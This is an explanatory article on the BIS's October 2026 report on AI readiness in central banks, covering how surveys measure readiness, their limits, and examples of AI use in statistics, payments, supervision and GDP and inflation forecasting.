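# AI readiness in central banks: the BIS report of October 2026

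## The report, its publisher and the terms it uses

*AI readiness in central banks* is a report on how prepared central banks are to use artificial intelligence (AI). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published it on 28 October 2026. Central banks own the BIS, which is based in Basel and serves as their bank and meeting place. The report is number 19 in the series of the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics (IFC), a forum of central bank statisticians and economists that the BIS hosts. The BIS's online entry lists Juan Pablo Cova as the only author, though such entries sometimes name just one of several authors.

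AI readiness is how well an institution's data, technology, staff and rules equip it to use AI effectively and safely. It differs from adoption, because a central bank can give every employee a chatbot and still lack the documented data, computers or internal rules it would need before relying on AI in its regular work.

In the abstract, Cova writes that AI is attracting significant interest in central banks because it could support a wide range of their activities. In the previous IFC report on the subject, *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) drew on a survey of 60 jurisdictions from late 2024 and found high interest but low adoption. Nearly all the central banks were using generative AI tools in some form, but most projects were still pilots (limited trials) and had not reached production (regular work). In early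 November 2026, the *Artificial intelligence* news page of the trade publication Central Banking listed a BIS survey, probably the one behind Cova's report, under a headline about the popularity of OpenAI's models. According to the page's summary, use of AI is now widespread, but concerns remain over cyber security and privacy. "Widespread" use may not indicate much change, since chatbots alone would have justified the description at almost every central bank in 2024.

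The Irving Fisher Committee (IFC) published the 2025 report with its standard notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS, the committee or its members. Recommendations in IFC reports are therefore advice from specialists to their colleagues, and no central bank has to follow them. Newspapers tend to attribute these reports to "the BIS", which overstates their standing.

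### The BIS and the Irving Fisher Committee

The BIS, founded in 1930, describes its purpose as promoting monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. It provides banking services to central banks, employs economists who publish research, and hosts committees in which officials from many countries meet. The best known of these is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees on minimum standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its members undertake to write those standards into their national rules.

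The IFC collects and spreads experience rather than setting standards of that kind. It surveys its members, organises workshops and training, and publishes bulletins, reports and short guidance notes. According to the Irving Fisher Committee's *2025 IFC Annual Report* (2026), it had 110 members at the end of 2025, including every central bank that belongs to the BIS, along with international and regional organisations whose work relates to central banking. The governors of the BIS's member banks oversee the committee, and Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, chairs it. In May 2025 the governors widened its remit from statistics to "issues related to data and their use in central banks", which is broad enough to include AI, a subject the committee had already been studying for years.

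The committee's members are statisticians, so they start from the data. Araujo and colleagues ended their report with four priorities, three of which concern data and the systems that carry them. They asked central banks to improve the quality of their data and metadata (the descriptions attached to data, such as definitions, units and sources), to make access and sharing easier, and to build modern, standardised data systems. The other priority is to teach staff about AI and data. A committee of security engineers or bank examiners would probably have chosen different priorities.

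### What central banks do and why AI is a delicate matter for them

A central bank issues the money of a country or currency area and conducts monetary policy, which means steering interest rates, usually to keep inflation low and stable. Central banks also compile official statistics on credit, banking and trade with other countries. They run or oversee the systems through which banks pay one another, manage the country's reserves of gold and foreign currency, and watch for weaknesses that could spread from one financial firm to the rest. Many also supervise individual banks, checking that each one obeys the rules and holds enough capital to survive losses.

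Much of this work consists of reading, calculating and forecasting, so AI could be used in many parts of it. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a group of central bank risk managers, lists data analysis, research, economic forecasting, payments, supervision and banknote production among the possible uses. The group also warned of risks to data security, errors that arise within AI models and damage to reputation.

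Companies that adopt AI face these risks too, but the risks are more serious for a central bank, partly because it holds records of individual loans, supervisors' private assessments of banks, payment flows, and unannounced interest rate decisions. If an employee pasted an examiner's file on a struggling bank into an outside chatbot and the text leaked, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, and a bank that would otherwise have recovered could fail. Finadium's *BIS weighs in on AI governance for central banks*, a trade site's digest of the risk managers' report, attributes central banks' exposure to the sensitivity of their data and their central role in financial markets.

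Central banks also depend more on credibility than companies do. If firms and workers expect the central bank to bring inflation down, they set prices and wages accordingly, which is part of how monetary policy works. Official statistics depend on the same trust, because they are of little use if people suspect that they are wrong. Araujo and colleagues warned that inaccurate or biased AI outputs, and a growing dependence on outside suppliers, could easily damage central banks' reputation as producers of reliable information and evidence-based policy. A company can simply correct an invented figure in an internal memo, but a central bank that had published the figure, or raised interest rates because of it, would have to explain itself to the public. This is one reason to keep people in charge of the decision itself. The BIS said in June 2024 that AI should not replace humans in setting interest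 rates, according to Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024).

Waiting still carries risks. Central banks forecast inflation badly after the COVID-19 pandemic, and better tools for reading data in real time might help them the next time. They also have to understand how the banks they supervise use AI, and an authority with no practical experience of the technology is poorly placed to question a bank about it. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (April 2026) covered a University of Cambridge survey in which only two in ten financial authorities reported advanced adoption of AI, while financial firms were adopting it at more than twice the authorities' rate.

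Central banks have one advantage over most organisations in their position because, as producers of official statistics, they have long had rules about who owns a data set, which standards it must meet, who reviews it and how to trace a published number back to its source. Araujo and colleagues argued that central banks can extend these rules to AI, since the output of an AI system depends on the quality of its input data. The argument is sound but covers only part of the problem. Good records of a number's source do not help much when a model misreads the number, or when the supplier changes the model without notice.

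### Machine learning, generative AI, language models and agents

Artificial intelligence is a broad label for computer systems that perform tasks requiring human-like intelligence. Central banks have for many years used one branch of it, machine learning, which finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify. The program works through many past cases and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the known outcomes, so the programmer does not write out the rule that links, say, a borrower's income to the chance of default. Such a model might estimate the risk of a loan, or pick out a figure in a bank's monthly return that looks like a typing error. It typically does one job, and building it takes suitable training data and someone who can code.

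Generative AI produces new text, computer code, images or other content, usually in reply to a request in ordinary language. It has removed much of the need for specialists. *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), a chapter of the BIS's Annual Economic Report, explains that a user can now describe a task in plain words, or give a few examples, without collecting training data or writing a program. An economist can ask the same system to summarise a speech, judge its tone and translate it. This ease of use affects readiness, because employees can start using such a tool long before their institution has decided how they should.

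A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model trained on a vast body of text, which can read, write and reason in language. It first turns words into lists of numbers, using the surrounding text to place words with related meanings close together. The BIS economists illustrate this with the word "bond". The model places it near "treasury" in a text about government borrowing, near "family" in a text about relatives, and near "spy" and "martini" in a text about James Bond. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word. Because a sentence can be highly probable as language and still be untrue, this method leads to the best-known fault of LLMs, hallucination, in which the model presents a false statement as fact and may invent a source to support it. The chapter also contains a passage on how LLMs fail at logical reasoning, but it describes the models of early 2024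 and is out of date.

*Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026) describes a practical use of LLMs in bank supervision, a procedure that compares the prospectuses of certain bank bonds with the capital rules the bonds must satisfy. These bonds are meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble, so a clause that departs from the rules can matter a great deal in a crisis. The procedure ranks the possible departures, and a supervisor then judges them. In tests on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and the Indian lender Yes Bank, it identified differences that later played a part in disputes over who should bear the losses.

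An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. An LLM asked about inflation writes an answer, whereas an agent asked to update an inflation forecast could fetch the new data, run the forecasting program, correct an error in the code and draft a note on the result. The agent needs permission to open files and run programs, and an early mistake can carry through to the end before anyone checks the work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a financial industry moving quickly from classical machine learning to generative AI and on to agents. Central Banking reported in autumn 2026 that Agustín Carstens, a former head of the BIS, has urged central banks to think about their role in a future of AI agents and considers them "lagging behind" on technology.

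### The BIS's earlier work on AI

The BIS's 2024 chapter, which Reuters called the institution's first major report on AI, described an "urgent need for central banks to raise their game", both as observers of AI's effects on the economy and as users of the technology. It proposed that central banks share data, tools and experience so that each would need less equipment and fewer specialists. The IFC surveyed its members that autumn. The risk managers' group published its guidance on governance in January 2025, and the IFC released the survey results in April as Report No 18. The results fed into BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), which the BIS submitted to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that October. The BIS again said that central banks and other authorities needed to "raise their game", as ABA Banking Journal's *BIS urges central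 banks to reconsider approach to AI* (2025) reported.

Official statisticians had meanwhile begun to use the word "readiness", at first to describe data. In its annual report of January 2026, the Irving Fisher Committee promised to support United Nations work on the "AI-readiness of data products", meaning whether an AI system can find published figures and interpret them correctly. Two months later, in a bulletin on generative AI, the committee suggested that central banks invest together in data-sharing techniques and open-source software to make their data "AI-ready". Cova's title applies the term to the central banks.

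## How a survey measures readiness

Researchers measure a central bank's AI readiness with a questionnaire, because they can't test a whole bank the way a statistician can test a published table, by giving it to an AI system and checking the answers. Cova's abstract gives no sample size, survey dates or scoring method. The best guide to the committee's approach is its survey of late 2024, which Araujo and colleagues wrote up. They thank Cova, among others, for comments.

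### What readiness consists of

*Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of organisations, which tied successful adoption of AI to a mix of strategy, data, knowledge, technical resources, culture and support from management. A review it cites adds conditions outside the organisation. In central banking, one such condition is procurement law, which can delay a bank that already has the money, the staff and a plan. The SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for central banks in Asia and the Pacific, reports in its survey *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) that one institution complained of purchasing rules that slow the acquisition of AI tools.

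The definition of readiness used so far has four parts, and each suggests its own checks:

- **Data:** whether records carry definitions, units and access rules that a program can read.
- **Technology:** whether the bank has somewhere to run a model on confidential material.
- **Staff:** whether it employs people who can build or buy a system and notice when it goes wrong.
- **Rules:** whether someone has decided which tools may handle which data, and who answers for mistakes.

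Willingness to use AI is different from readiness for it. Wang and colleagues point out that a person may be happy to use an AI system while believing that the people and institutions around them are badly prepared for it, and that a well-equipped organisation may employ people who would rather not use it. A central bank that ranks AI as a top strategic priority has stated an intention, but this reveals little about its computing equipment.

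An overall score is hard to design because strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a bank rates 5 out of 5 on data, technology and staff but 1 on rules. Its average is 4, the same as a bank that rates 4 on everything, even though it has not decided whether an examiner's file may go into its powerful tools. Scoring each bank by its weakest part would give 1 and 4, which is more sensible for confidential work but too harsh for translating press releases, where weak rules do little harm. The right way to combine the parts depends on what the bank wants to do.

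### Readiness for which application

Wang and colleagues make this objection to readiness scores in general. They recruited 982 people through Prolific, an online service that finds paid research participants, and showed them up to 17 cards. Each card described one challenge for AI or robotics, such as medical diagnostics, battery quality control or robot chefs. Participants rated each challenge from 1 to 5 on its significance, its complexity and the community's readiness to deal with it.

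Average readiness ranged from 2.36 for robot spa therapists to 3.64 for smart travel. When participants found a challenge one point more complex than their own average, they rated readiness about 0.21 points lower. People who found the challenges more complex on average did not give significantly lower readiness ratings overall, so comparing only each person's averages would have missed the link.

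In the study's headline result, stable differences between people account for 32.5% of the variation in readiness ratings, and the other 67.5% is among the ratings that each person gave. The 67.5% includes random error, so it supports judging readiness one application at a time less strongly than it appears to. The variance of the card averages is about 0.1, against a total variance of 1.36, so differences between applications on which the participants agreed explain roughly 7% of the variation. The rest of the 67.5% combines personal views of particular cards with random error, and the study can't separate them because each rating came from a single question. The participants were also members of an online panel judging a loosely defined "community", and they all saw the cards in the same order.

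A central bank's readiness depends on the application. To translate published speeches, a bank needs a chatbot licence and someone to check the translation. To search examiners' files, it needs a secure machine, labelled documents, access rules and supervisors who will spot a misreading. To let an agent correct errors in payment statistics, it also needs a log of every change and a way to undo it. A single rating such as "moderately ready" would hide the fact that a bank could be ready to translate speeches tomorrow but years away from letting an agent change its statistics.

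### The 2024 questionnaire

The committee collected answers between September and November 2024. The survey's 30 questions covered strategy and budgets, expected effects, current uses, internal policies and risks, computing, and cooperation with other central banks. The question on the state of adoption probably comes closest to measuring readiness. It had five possible answers: no AI in use, a few pilots, limited production, a number of projects in production, and widespread use in production. Members also reported whether they had guidelines for AI, who ran their projects, whether they could use cloud computing, and whether they restricted the use of confidential data in AI tools.

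The questionnaire asked surprisingly little about data, given that it came from a committee of statisticians. Members listed the data sources behind each project, and they could name data quality as a topic likely to attract interest in future. No question asked whether a bank had documented its data or could give an AI system access to them. Skills were mainly options in lists of challenges and risks, so the survey did not measure how many employees a bank had trained. It therefore measured interest, adoption, computing and rules much better than data or staff, yet the priorities that Araujo and colleagues drew from it concern data and staff.

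A few questions also mix facts with opinions. Members could answer the question on ethics by ticking that their board was well versed in AI, that they had well-established policies, or that industry had done enough. A bank that had done nothing could only choose "other".

### Turning answers into scores

Araujo and colleagues reported the answers question by question and did not combine them into an overall readiness score. They did use scores for one comparison, between the effect members expected from AI in each area of central banking and the number of projects under way there. From this they found that projects in cyber security lag behind expectations.

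They scored expectations by averaging the members' answers, with 5 points for "highly impactful", 4 for "moderately", 3 for "slightly", 2 for "not impactful at all" and 1 for "not sure". An unsure member therefore lowers the average more than a member who expects no impact. If five of ten members expect a high impact and five are unsure, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had expected a slight impact.

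They put the number of projects on a scale from 1 to 5 as well, with 1 for the area with the fewest and 5 for the area with the most. The usual formula for this is

score = 1 + 4 × (projects − fewest) ÷ (most − fewest).

When the area with the fewest projects has 4 and the area with the most has 24, an area with 14 scores 3. If every count grew tenfold, the scores would stay the same. The scale can therefore rank areas within one survey, but it cannot show growth from one survey to the next. Expectation scores and project scores also measure different things, so the size of the gap between them on the chart has no natural meaning. It is still fair to say that cyber security had few projects given the high expectations for it.

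### Who replied and who did not

Of the 60 respondents in 2024, 48% were from Europe, 28% from Asia and Oceania, and 18% from the Americas. Only three were African: Angola, Egypt and South Africa. The list includes 18 national central banks from the euro area, a separate entry for the European Union, and the BIS. China and the United Kingdom are missing. Araujo and colleagues sorted the sample by continent rather than by income. No country that the World Bank classes as low-income is on the list, so the results are a poor guide to central banks in the poorest countries. Each reply counted equally, so Malta had the same weight as the United States.

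A survey's result can be far from the true figure when many members do not reply. Suppose a committee has 110 members, 55 of them reply, and 44 of those use generative AI. The share among respondents is 44 out of 55, or 80%. If none of the 55 silent members uses generative AI, the share among all members is 44 out of 110, or 40%. If all of them do, it is 99 out of 110, or 90%. This range of 50 percentage points equals the share of members that did not reply, so only more replies, not better wording, can narrow it.

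The real figures for 2024 give a similar range. The Irving Fisher Committee has 110 members, but three of them, the central banks of Bahrain and Mauritania and the Arab Monetary Fund, joined only in 2025. If no members left, it had 107 at the time of the survey. Of the 60 respondents, 88%, or about 53, said they used generative AI. The share among all members could therefore have been anywhere from 50%, if none of the 47 members that did not respond used it, to 93%, if all of them did. This range is approximate, because the survey counted jurisdictions and some members are international organisations.

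Neither extreme is likely. A bank with no AI projects had less reason to answer a questionnaire that asked it to describe each project under seven headings, so the members that did not reply probably used AI less than the others. If half of them used generative AI, the overall share would have been just over 70%. The SEACEN Centre's survey is limited evidence about the banks that did not take part. Eight of its 19 respondents come from places that are not on the committee's list, among them Bangladesh, Cambodia, Fiji, Nepal and Timor-Leste. Only two of the 19 reported no use of AI, so at least six of those eight used it. The survey took place later and covered AI of any kind, but its results suggest that the 50% limit is too low.

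Even a full set of replies would be self-reported. One official or department answers for an organisation that may employ thousands, and may not know about a pilot elsewhere in the bank or about colleagues who use a chatbot on their own phones. The committee's contacts are largely statisticians, which may partly explain why so many of the reported projects were in statistics. A central bank may also want to appear modern to its peers, or to appear careful, and nobody checked the answers against the systems in use.

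Small changes in a question can also shift the result considerably. In the SEACEN Centre's survey, 17 of the 19 institutions said they were actively using AI tools. Yet the centre's summary puts use in economic analysis and forecasting at 95%, or 18 institutions, one more than said they were using AI at all. The figure probably includes planned uses. When the centre asked which departments used AI tools, only 11 institutions named macroeconomic research and modelling.

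### Why the surveys' figures differ

Several other organisations have surveyed central banks about AI since 2024, and their results range from near-universal use to hardly any in core work. Most of the variation comes from whom they asked and what they counted.

The SEACEN Centre invited 33 central banks and monetary authorities to fill in an online form, and 19 did, a response rate of 58%. It defined AI broadly, including rule-based expert systems, in which a programmer writes the rules by hand, as well as language models, and it counted pilots and small experiments within a single department. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gathered answers from 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, but most were financial firms and AI suppliers, and only 130 were central banks or other financial regulators. Its fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, Reuters reported. Partners including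 the BIS and the International Monetary Fund helped distribute the questionnaire, so it is hard to know how many organisations saw it and ignored it.

The trade publication Central Banking sends its annual benchmarks to particular departments. When it asked about risk departments, 19 of the 48 respondents said they did not use AI at all (*Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*). The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, drew on a working group of just ten central banks that together manage about $6.5 trillion. NDTV reported the results in November 2025 in *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar*.

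| Survey | Replies from central banks or regulators | What it measured | Result | Weight of one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues | 60 | Generative AI anywhere in the institution | 88% use it | 1.7 points |
| SEACEN Centre | 19 | Any AI, pilots included | 89% use it | 5.3 points |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 | Stage of adoption | 48% exploring or not engaged | 0.8 points |
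| Central Banking | 48 | AI in the risk department | 39.6% use none | 2.1 points |
| OMFIF, as reported by NDTV | 10 | AI in core operations | Not a core part at most | 10 points |

One central bank could truthfully give a different answer in each of the five rows. For example, a respondent to the SEACEN Centre reported that its only formal use of AI was a coding assistant in the information technology department. That bank counts among the 89%. If Central Banking had asked its risk managers, they would have been among the 39.6%, and the bank would have told OMFIF that AI had no part in core operations.

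The close match between the first two rows is partly coincidence, since 88% covers only generative AI while 89% covers almost anything called AI. The samples also overlap, with 11 of the SEACEN Centre's respondents coming from places on the committee's list. The centre warns against mistaking the high rate for "uniform capability".

Cambridge's figure is probably lower because its 130 authorities include regulators that are not central banks, and because its scale begins with a stage called "exploring", where a bank whose economists try out a chatbot might well put itself. The scale still comes closer to measuring readiness than a yes-or-no question does, because it separates authorities that are experimenting from the 18% that are extending AI across their work.

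The last column of the table shows how much one reply changes each result. In the SEACEN Centre's survey, 84% of institutions named risk management and cyber security as a barrier to AI and 79% named technical and data problems, a difference of one institution. NDTV's opening sentence applies OMFIF's result to most of the world's central banks, but ten central banks are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

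### Which results can show a trend

Comparing these surveys cannot show change over time, because the questions and the institutions also changed. Measuring a trend requires asking the same banks the same question each time. The 2024 survey is the natural starting point, since the committee's earlier reports, in 2015 and 2021, were about "big data".

Even a repeat of the 2024 questionnaire could mislead if the respondents changed. About seven of the 60 respondents did not yet use generative AI. If only those seven failed to reply the next time, the reported share using it would rise from 88% to 100% even if no bank had changed what it does. Publishing results for the banks that answered both times would avoid this problem.

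The share of banks using generative AI would be a poor measure of progress because it was already close to its maximum. Answers to the five-step question on the state of adoption can change far more, and a shift from "few pilot projects" to "a number of projects in production" would be meaningful. Questions about guidelines, cloud access and restrictions on confidential data should also be comparable between surveys if the wording stays the same. Opinions about the effect of AI "in the next two years" are less comparable because the phrase now refers to a different period and to much stronger models.

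Central Banking surveys economics departments on how much AI is affecting their work. Its *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* gives an average rating of three out of five, up by nearly 50% on 2023 and 2024, so the earlier average must have been about two. The direction is believable, but the percentage means little because a rating of four does not represent twice as much impact as a rating of two.

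In an optional question on the 2024 questionnaire, members also gave the share of their total budget intended for AI three years earlier, at the time, and three years ahead. The usual answer for 2024 was under 5%. Almost half expected to reach at least 5% within three years, by the autumn of 2027, and a later survey can check that forecast.

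## What central banks use AI for

Araujo and colleagues wrote that 88% of the central banks in the committee's 2024 survey used generative AI, trying it for tasks such as information retrieval, programming and data analysis. A third of the banks discussed the internal use of AI extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all, according to a chart in the BIS's report to the G20. Cova's abstract gives no adoption figures, so the evidence on what has changed since 2024 comes from narrower surveys of particular departments.

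### Adoption since 2024

The largest reported change is in supervision. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) puts the share of supervisory authorities using AI for supervision at more than 75%, up from 24.2% a year earlier. The newer figure is slightly too high, because nine of the 35 institutions that answered (25.7%) reported no use, which leaves 26 users, or 74%. The share still tripled in a year, and a change in respondents is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

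Economics departments report slower change. According to Central Banking's *AI impact and usage growing in central bank economics departments* (2026), the share of departments that see "little impact" from AI on their work is the lowest since the question first appeared in 2023, and some now report a "major impact" for the first time. Adoption is rising everywhere, though it differs between regions.

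There is much less evidence on how AI use differs between richer and poorer economies. Most of the SEACEN Centre's respondents used AI, including central banks in several of Asia's poorer countries, so basic use is not confined to rich ones. This is unsurprising, since a chatbot subscription costs little and needs only an ordinary computer. A wider gap probably opens later, when a bank needs its own servers, well-documented data and staff who can build and maintain a system, but none of these surveys measures that gap directly.

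### Statistics and payments

Statistics departments took up machine learning early because they check huge numbers of similar records. Commercial banks regularly report their loans, deposits and securities to the central bank, and statisticians have to find the errors before they publish the totals. A model trained on earlier reports estimates what each entry should be and ranks the entries by how far they differ from the estimates. If a bank that normally reports €520 million of mortgages reports €5.2 billion, the model puts that entry at the top of the list, and a statistician calls the bank to ask whether it has bought another lender or misplaced a decimal point. The ranking doesn't show which of the two happened, so the model should not correct the figure by itself.

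Language models extend this work to text. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues point out in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* that central banks use and produce large amounts of text. A language model could, for example, read a company's description of its business and propose an industry code, and a statistician would then decide the doubtful cases.

Payments require a different method because a suspicious pattern may consist of transfers that each look normal. A launderer can split a sum among accounts at different banks and recombine it abroad, so each bank sees only part of the route. Project Aurora, run by the Nordic centre of the BIS's Innovation Hub, combined machine learning, network analysis that maps the links between accounts, and techniques that protect privacy when banks pool their data. Fintech News Switzerland reported that in its first phase, which ended in 2023,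 the project detected up to three times as many complex laundering schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%.

Suppose investigators receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. If the real ones triple to 150 and the 950 false ones fall by 80% to 190, 44% of the remaining 340 alerts are real, compared with 5% before. This is the best case, because both of Aurora's figures are maximums. The project also used artificial payment data, in which the researchers knew where the laundering was, whereas investigators working on real payments rarely find out how many schemes they missed. A high score from a model is only a reason to investigate, so they still have to obtain the records and build a case.

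### Supervision, office work and coding

Central Banking found that supervisors use AI most for summarising, and that larger teams use it more than smaller ones. An examiner preparing an inspection may have thousands of pages of board minutes, audit reports and risk policies to review. A language model can summarise these documents, or answer a question about them and point to the relevant passages, which the examiner then reads.

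This works well for finding a particular clause. It is riskier when the examiner wants to know whether the documents contain anything worrying, because checking the passages a summary cites will not reveal the ones it left out. Perez-Cruz and colleagues' procedure for screening bank bonds is safer in this respect, because the supervisor at least knows which rules the system was checking. Raven, another project of the Innovation Hub's Nordic centre, is meant to help authorities assess how prepared their country's financial system is for cyber attacks.

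Office tasks are similar in most departments. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) lists scanning market news, flagging anomalies and summarising reports as typical uses of AI. A European official told the think tank's working group that AI can clear routine bottlenecks and ease the burden on small teams, and others saw potential in using it to screen environmental and social data on investments. In these tasks, the system supplies a draft or a list, and the employee corrects it and answers for the result.

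As a use of AI, coding has an advantage over most office work because a program can be tested. An economist describes a calculation in ordinary language, the model writes the code, and the economist runs it on an example with a known answer. This makes a wrong result obvious, whereas an incorrect sentence in a summary may look correct. But a program can pass tests on last year's data and still fail when a statistical office changes the format of a file.

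All of this relies on reviewers who know the work well enough to spot a mistake. In slides published by the Bank of England, Nakamura says that AI agents could replace the work of junior economists and analysts, and asks where senior staff would then come from.

### Australia: indicators from interviews with firms

The Reserve Bank of Australia regularly interviews firms about their sales, hiring, prices and wages, and staff write up each conversation. The notes contain information that appears only later in official statistics, but staff cannot reread 25 years of them before a policy meeting. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), by Gray, Lattimore and colleagues at the bank, describes a tool for going through the notes.

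The tool adds each new note to the full archive as it becomes available. Analysts can search the archive for topics such as labour shortages. The tool also uses older text-analysis methods and language models to measure how often firms talk about a topic, whether their tone is positive or negative, and how uncertain they sound. It extracts numbers as well. If a note records that a retailer expects to raise pay by 3.5% next year, the tool can store 3.5 as that firm's expected wage growth. Averaging such figures over many interviews produces a data series that an economist can plot or put into a forecasting model.

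The bank's economists tested the series on wage growth, for which official figures are published only some weeks after a quarter ends. They compared how accurately the best existing models estimated wage growth in the current quarter with and without the indicators from the interviews.

The difficulty with such a test is that text yields a great many possible indicators, while 25 years contain only 100 quarters. An ordinary regression given dozens of indicators will fit the past closely by picking up coincidences, and then predict badly. The economists therefore used methods designed for many predictors. A well-known method of this kind, the lasso, chooses the weights β on the indicators to minimise

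sum of squared errors + λ × sum of |β|.

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight. As λ rises, the lasso drops indicators that improve accuracy too little to offset the penalty, leaving a few useful ones.

Adding the interview indicators significantly improved the estimates of wage growth, and a few indicators accounted for most of the gain. This is unusual in economic forecasting, where useful information tends to be spread over many series, and it makes it easier for staff to check whether the indicators make sense. The result applies only to wages and does not show whether the tool would improve forecasts of output or how much time the search function saves. The firms are also not a random sample, and a change in how staff write their notes could look like a change in the economy.

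### The Czech Republic: a GDP forecast without human judgement

The Czech National Bank compared AI's GDP forecasts with those of its own economists. Its governor presented the comparison in *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University that the BIS republished in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) attributes the lecture's claim to the BIS, but the BIS routinely reposts central bankers' speeches without endorsing them.

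The task is "nowcasting", or estimating growth in the current quarter before the official figure exists. The bank uses dozens of indicators that arrive earlier than GDP, some of them weekly, such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. It began adding machine learning to the process in 2023.

The model is a random forest, which combines 1,000 simple models called decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. The first question might be whether electricity use rose by more than 1%, and the next whether truck traffic fell. The tree's forecast is the average growth in past quarters with the same answers. A single tree is unreliable, because a slightly different set of past quarters would have produced different questions. The forest builds each tree from a random part of the data and averages the 1,000 forecasts.

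The gain from averaging depends on how different the trees are. If the forecasts of single trees have variance σ², any two of them have correlation ρ, and there are B trees, the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ B.

With 1,000 trees, the second term almost disappears. If ρ is 0.3, the variance falls to about 30% of a single tree's, and another thousand trees would barely reduce it further. Each tree is given different data to lower ρ, which reduces the variance that more trees cannot remove.

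Averaging does not reduce errors that all the trees share. Each tree's forecast is an average of growth rates in the training data, so an ordinary random forest can't forecast a fall in GDP deeper than any in that data. In a new kind of crisis, economists have an advantage if they know, for example, that the government has just closed factories.

Since 2023 the bank has run the forest on the same day its economists make their forecast, using the same data. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, while nobody adjusted the forest's forecast. The average error was 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the forest. So if the economy grew by 0.5% in a quarter, a typical forecast would have been about 0.3% or 0.7%.

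The bank made each forecast before the GDP figure came out, which makes this live comparison stronger evidence than most forecasting studies provide. Researchers who test a model on past data already know what happened and can unintentionally choose the version that fits it.

The sample is small, though. EconoTimes doesn't give the number of quarters, but there were only 15 from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. If the bank averaged the absolute errors, a gap of 0.01 percentage points in the average adds up to 0.15 points over 15 quarters. A single quarter in which the economists were 0.15 points closer than the machine would account for the whole gap. Statistical offices also often revise GDP growth by more than 0.01 points, so a revision could reverse the order. The result is effectively a tie, and it doesn't yet confirm the governor's prediction that the machine will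 soon be better.

The test also began after the large swings in output during the pandemic, and in calm periods a very simple forecast can do well. If quarterly growth always lay between 0.3% and 0.7%, a constant forecast of 0.5% would never be wrong by more than 0.2 percentage points. EconoTimes reports no comparison with such a rule, so it is unclear how much skill either side needed.

The economists used all the bank's models, probably including the forest, so the two forecasts were not independent. In effect, the bank compared the forest alone with the forest plus several other models and the staff's judgement, and these additions barely improved accuracy on average. The result can still help a bank decide how its economists should spend their time. They could use the forest for the routine estimate and concentrate on quarters in which something has happened that the data do not yet show.

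Other research supports the choice of method. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a random forest beat the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the Czech finance ministry and the Czech National Bank. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compared several methods on Dutch GDP from 1992 to 2018. The random forest was the most accurate on average for the current and coming quarters. The dynamic factor model, an older statistical method that reduces many indicators to a few common movements, was better for quarters that had ended but had no official figure yet. According to Central Banking's *AI forecasting outperforms traditional methods*, economists at Sweden's central bank also forecast GDP and inflation accurately with random forests and neural networks, but they recommend using them alongside existing models.

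### From GDP to inflation

Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank has to forecast inflation that far ahead when it sets them. A good estimate of this quarter's GDP is only a small part of what it needs. Nakamura accepts that AI can improve estimates of the present and near future, but leaves open whether it can improve forecasts for the medium and long term.

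Older models can also miss changes in behaviour. In a speech in April 2026, Michl, the governor of the Czech National Bank, recalled how the bank's main model had missed one. Interest rates on the koruna were far above those on the euro, so Czech companies had begun to borrow in euros, which weakened the effect of the bank's rates on the economy. The model, a set of equations describing how households, firms and the central bank respond to one another, did not include this. A random forest would not necessarily have done better, because it would have needed data on euro borrowing and past episodes from which to learn the consequences.

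Blaha (2026), also at the Czech National Bank, uses a method related to the random forest to forecast the whole range of possible inflation rates rather than a single number. This helps policymakers who want to know how likely inflation is to exceed, say, 4%. The method improved on conventional linear models.

Blaha also addresses the common complaint that nobody can explain machine learning forecasts. The solution is the Shapley value, which divides a forecast among the inputs. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2% without any information on energy prices or wages, 2.6% with energy prices, 2.4% with wages and 3.2% with both. Energy prices add 0.6 points if they come first and 0.8 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.7. The share of wages is 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 1.2 points. A policymaker can then see that the forecast rose mainly because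 of energy prices. But the calculation only describes the model and doesn't prove that energy prices cause the inflation.

The Czech National Bank has also tried large language models. For *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, its staff simply asked OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, both since superseded, what inflation would be. Newer models may well give better answers, but testing them is difficult. If a model is asked to "forecast" inflation for 2022, the actual figure may have been in its training data. Only forecasts of future inflation are a reliable test, and they take years to accumulate.

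### Too slow or rightly careful

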